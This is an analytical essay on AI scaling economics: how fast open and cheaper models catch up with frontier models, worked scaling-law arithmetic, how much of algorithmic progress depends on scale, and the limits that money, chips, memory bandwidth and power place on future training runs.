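Open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by about four months, according to Patel's figures. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.7 was about the same, so a new tier seems to give a lead that competitors can close in about four months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* adds that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year.

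The price difference is very large while the lead lasts. In tests of data-analysis agents, *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) calculates that GPT-6 Astra costs $8.46 per task and the open model GLM at most $0.055, at list prices from October. Paying about 150 times as much is justified only if Astra is much better or the mistakes it avoids are very expensive.

Cheaper models may not catch up as completely as benchmarks suggest. They are also trained partly on the leading models' outputs, so they would have less to train on if nobody paid for the next expensive model.

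### Will small budgets catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will eventually make the abilities of all models converge. They compare a leader whose training budget grows 3.57-fold a year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. Their scaling law is:

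loss = 1.7 + 1070 × compute^(−0.155)

If the two start level, with $1,000 buying 10^20 FLOP, the formula gives these results:

| Years | Leader's advantage in compute | Meek model's avoidable error | Leader's avoidable error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | 45× | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580× | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000× | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

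The difference between the two models peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader's budget keeps growing exponentially. Both models are approaching the same floor, so the leader has less and less left to gain.

The difference in what two models can do may grow even as the difference in their loss shrinks. After ten years the leader has only a seventh of the small model's avoidable error. If the length of task a model can complete is inversely proportional to that error, the leader could then complete tasks about seven times as long, and the ratio keeps rising. Gundlach and colleagues recognise part of this problem, calculating that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that need several correct answers in a row. The small model eventually catches up on a task of fixed length, but the leader can stay ahead indefinitely if people keep finding uses for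 longer tasks.

The evidence supports convergence better for people who use models than for those who train them. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens quickly approached the overall record on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. This makes sense because when the cost of running a model falls tenfold, a customer can use one ten times as large, which under the Chinchilla rule has had a hundred times the training compute. For models with small training budgets, the researchers had to use the number of parameters as a rough substitute for compute. They found that the gap was constant or even growing, and they call the data inconclusive.

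They also warn that their argument may fail for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, because models trained that way no longer all learn to imitate the same human text. It may also fail in direct competition, where being slightly better can be enough to win nearly every time. Both exceptions have become more important since they wrote. A proof of an open problem or an attack on a defended network is still valuable even if another model predicts ordinary text almost as well.

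### Methods that work only at scale

The argument for convergence also assumes that better methods help a small developer as much as a large one, an assumption that Gundlach's own later work challenges. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 2.8-fold figure, considered whether new methods change the scaling exponents and judged the effect negligible. If so, a method that halves the compute needed for a small model also halves it for a large one.

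Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Most of the improvements each saved less than half of the compute. Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, while multiplying their separate effects would predict 21.7 times. The usual estimate of the efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 is 22,000 times.

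They traced most of the missing progress to the change from LSTMs to transformers. Transformers' error fell faster as compute grew, so their advantage increased with scale. Suppose, using invented numbers, that error falls as compute^-0.08 with the old method and compute^-0.10 with the new one. To reach the same error, the old method needs compute proportional to the new one's compute raised to the power 0.10 ÷ 0.08, or 1.25. The new method's advantage therefore grows as compute^0.25, or tenfold for every 10,000-fold increase in compute.

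In the experiments, transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at one level of error and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Extrapolating the trend to 2023 levels of compute gives a 352-fold gain for early transformers. The Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data multiplies that gain by another 3.7, because the older rule became less accurate as models grew. The full reconstruction gives a total gain of 3,360 times, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

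This is a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the measured exponents would change the totals a lot. The study also left out reinforcement learning and did not test better training data, which Patel and Han found to be the main source of progress in pretraining. The general point is more secure than the figure of 352, because the advantage of transformers already grew within the range tested.

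Better methods and more compute are therefore often not separate causes. The transformer was a human idea, but on these figures it was equivalent to using roughly 8 times the compute in small models and hundreds of times in large ones. The full gain required both the idea and the companies that paid for larger runs, since LSTMs would have made much poorer use of the same money. Sutton's essay doesn't require choosing between ideas and scale, because it recommends the methods that gain most from growing computation, and the transformer is a very good example.

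Measured progress in methods also depends on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models run only part of the model for each token. A series of ever larger ones improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary transformers, its advantage stays at about twofold, so the same series shows no progress in methods.

For forecasts, the important question is what happens to methods if compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates an extreme case:

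capability = min(algorithms, compute) × compute

With compute at 20, improving the algorithms from 10 to 100 only raises capability from 200 to 400, because there is too little compute to use the rest of the improvement. But the paper suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected compute to grow. If it stopped growing, they might look for and find different ones.

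Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers whether AI could keep improving its own methods faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. He agrees that scale-dependent methods make this less likely, but he thinks the effect is small. In his hypothetical example, a company triples its training compute in a year. Matching the new model with the old methods would take 3.3 times the compute the company used. If the company tested the new methods at last year's scale, the gain would be 2.5 times. Most of the gain remains at the smaller scale because compute grew only threefold in that year, compared with a millionfold or more since 2012.

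Davidson's conclusion depends on his guess that companies measure their progress every few months, and he asks them to publish the results at both scales. Those results would also help interpret METR's finding that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute. The new methods may still have needed the usual growth in compute to work so well.

### Money, chips and power

Scale-dependent methods favour the few companies that can afford large experiments. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) says that a leading model now costs billions of dollars to develop and that only five companies have been able to spend that much. It judged in the second quarter of 2026 that three of them, Meta, xAI and Google, were getting poor results for their money. Google has since come close to the leaders with Gemini 4, but Meta and xAI are still evidence that a large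 budget isn't enough. According to Epoch AI (2026), single data centres now cost about as much as AI companies' yearly revenues, which were tens of billions of dollars in 2025.

Chips may become a tighter limit than they have been. Second Thoughts estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, or nearly fivefold a year. Much of that growth was from a very small base, and according to Epoch, the computing power of chips sold has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while training compute grows fourfold a year. If both rates continued, the largest run's share of all chips would grow 1.6-fold each year. A company that used a tenth of its chips for its largest run would need all of them within five years, unless it bought a growing share of the world's supply or trained for longer.

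Larger models also need more memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read stored data, because chips must read the parameters used to produce each token. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that total bandwidth has grown 4.1-fold a year, to 70 million terabytes per second in March 2026. This growth is fast enough to serve considerably larger models, but reasoning models and agents compete for the same capacity.

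A single training run already needs about as much power as a city. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy about 320,000 H100 chips for 90 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, the run needs about 450 megawatts. Ten times the compute in the same time would take 4.5 gigawatts, the output of four or five large nuclear reactors. Newer chips do more work per unit of energy, so the real figure would be lower, but building power stations takes longer than ordering chips.

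The cost of the next few tiers depends most on whether methods keep improving. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today and compute per dollar grows 1.4-fold each year. With an exponent of 0.1 and no better methods, a run five years from now that halved the avoidable error would cost about $190 billion. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154, it would cost about $30 billion and could come in a little over three years. If methods also improved 2.8-fold a year, as *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* assumes, the $190 billion run would cost only about $1.1 billion. But researchers measured that rate while compute was growing rapidly, so a company that holds its budget steady can't count on all of that improvement.
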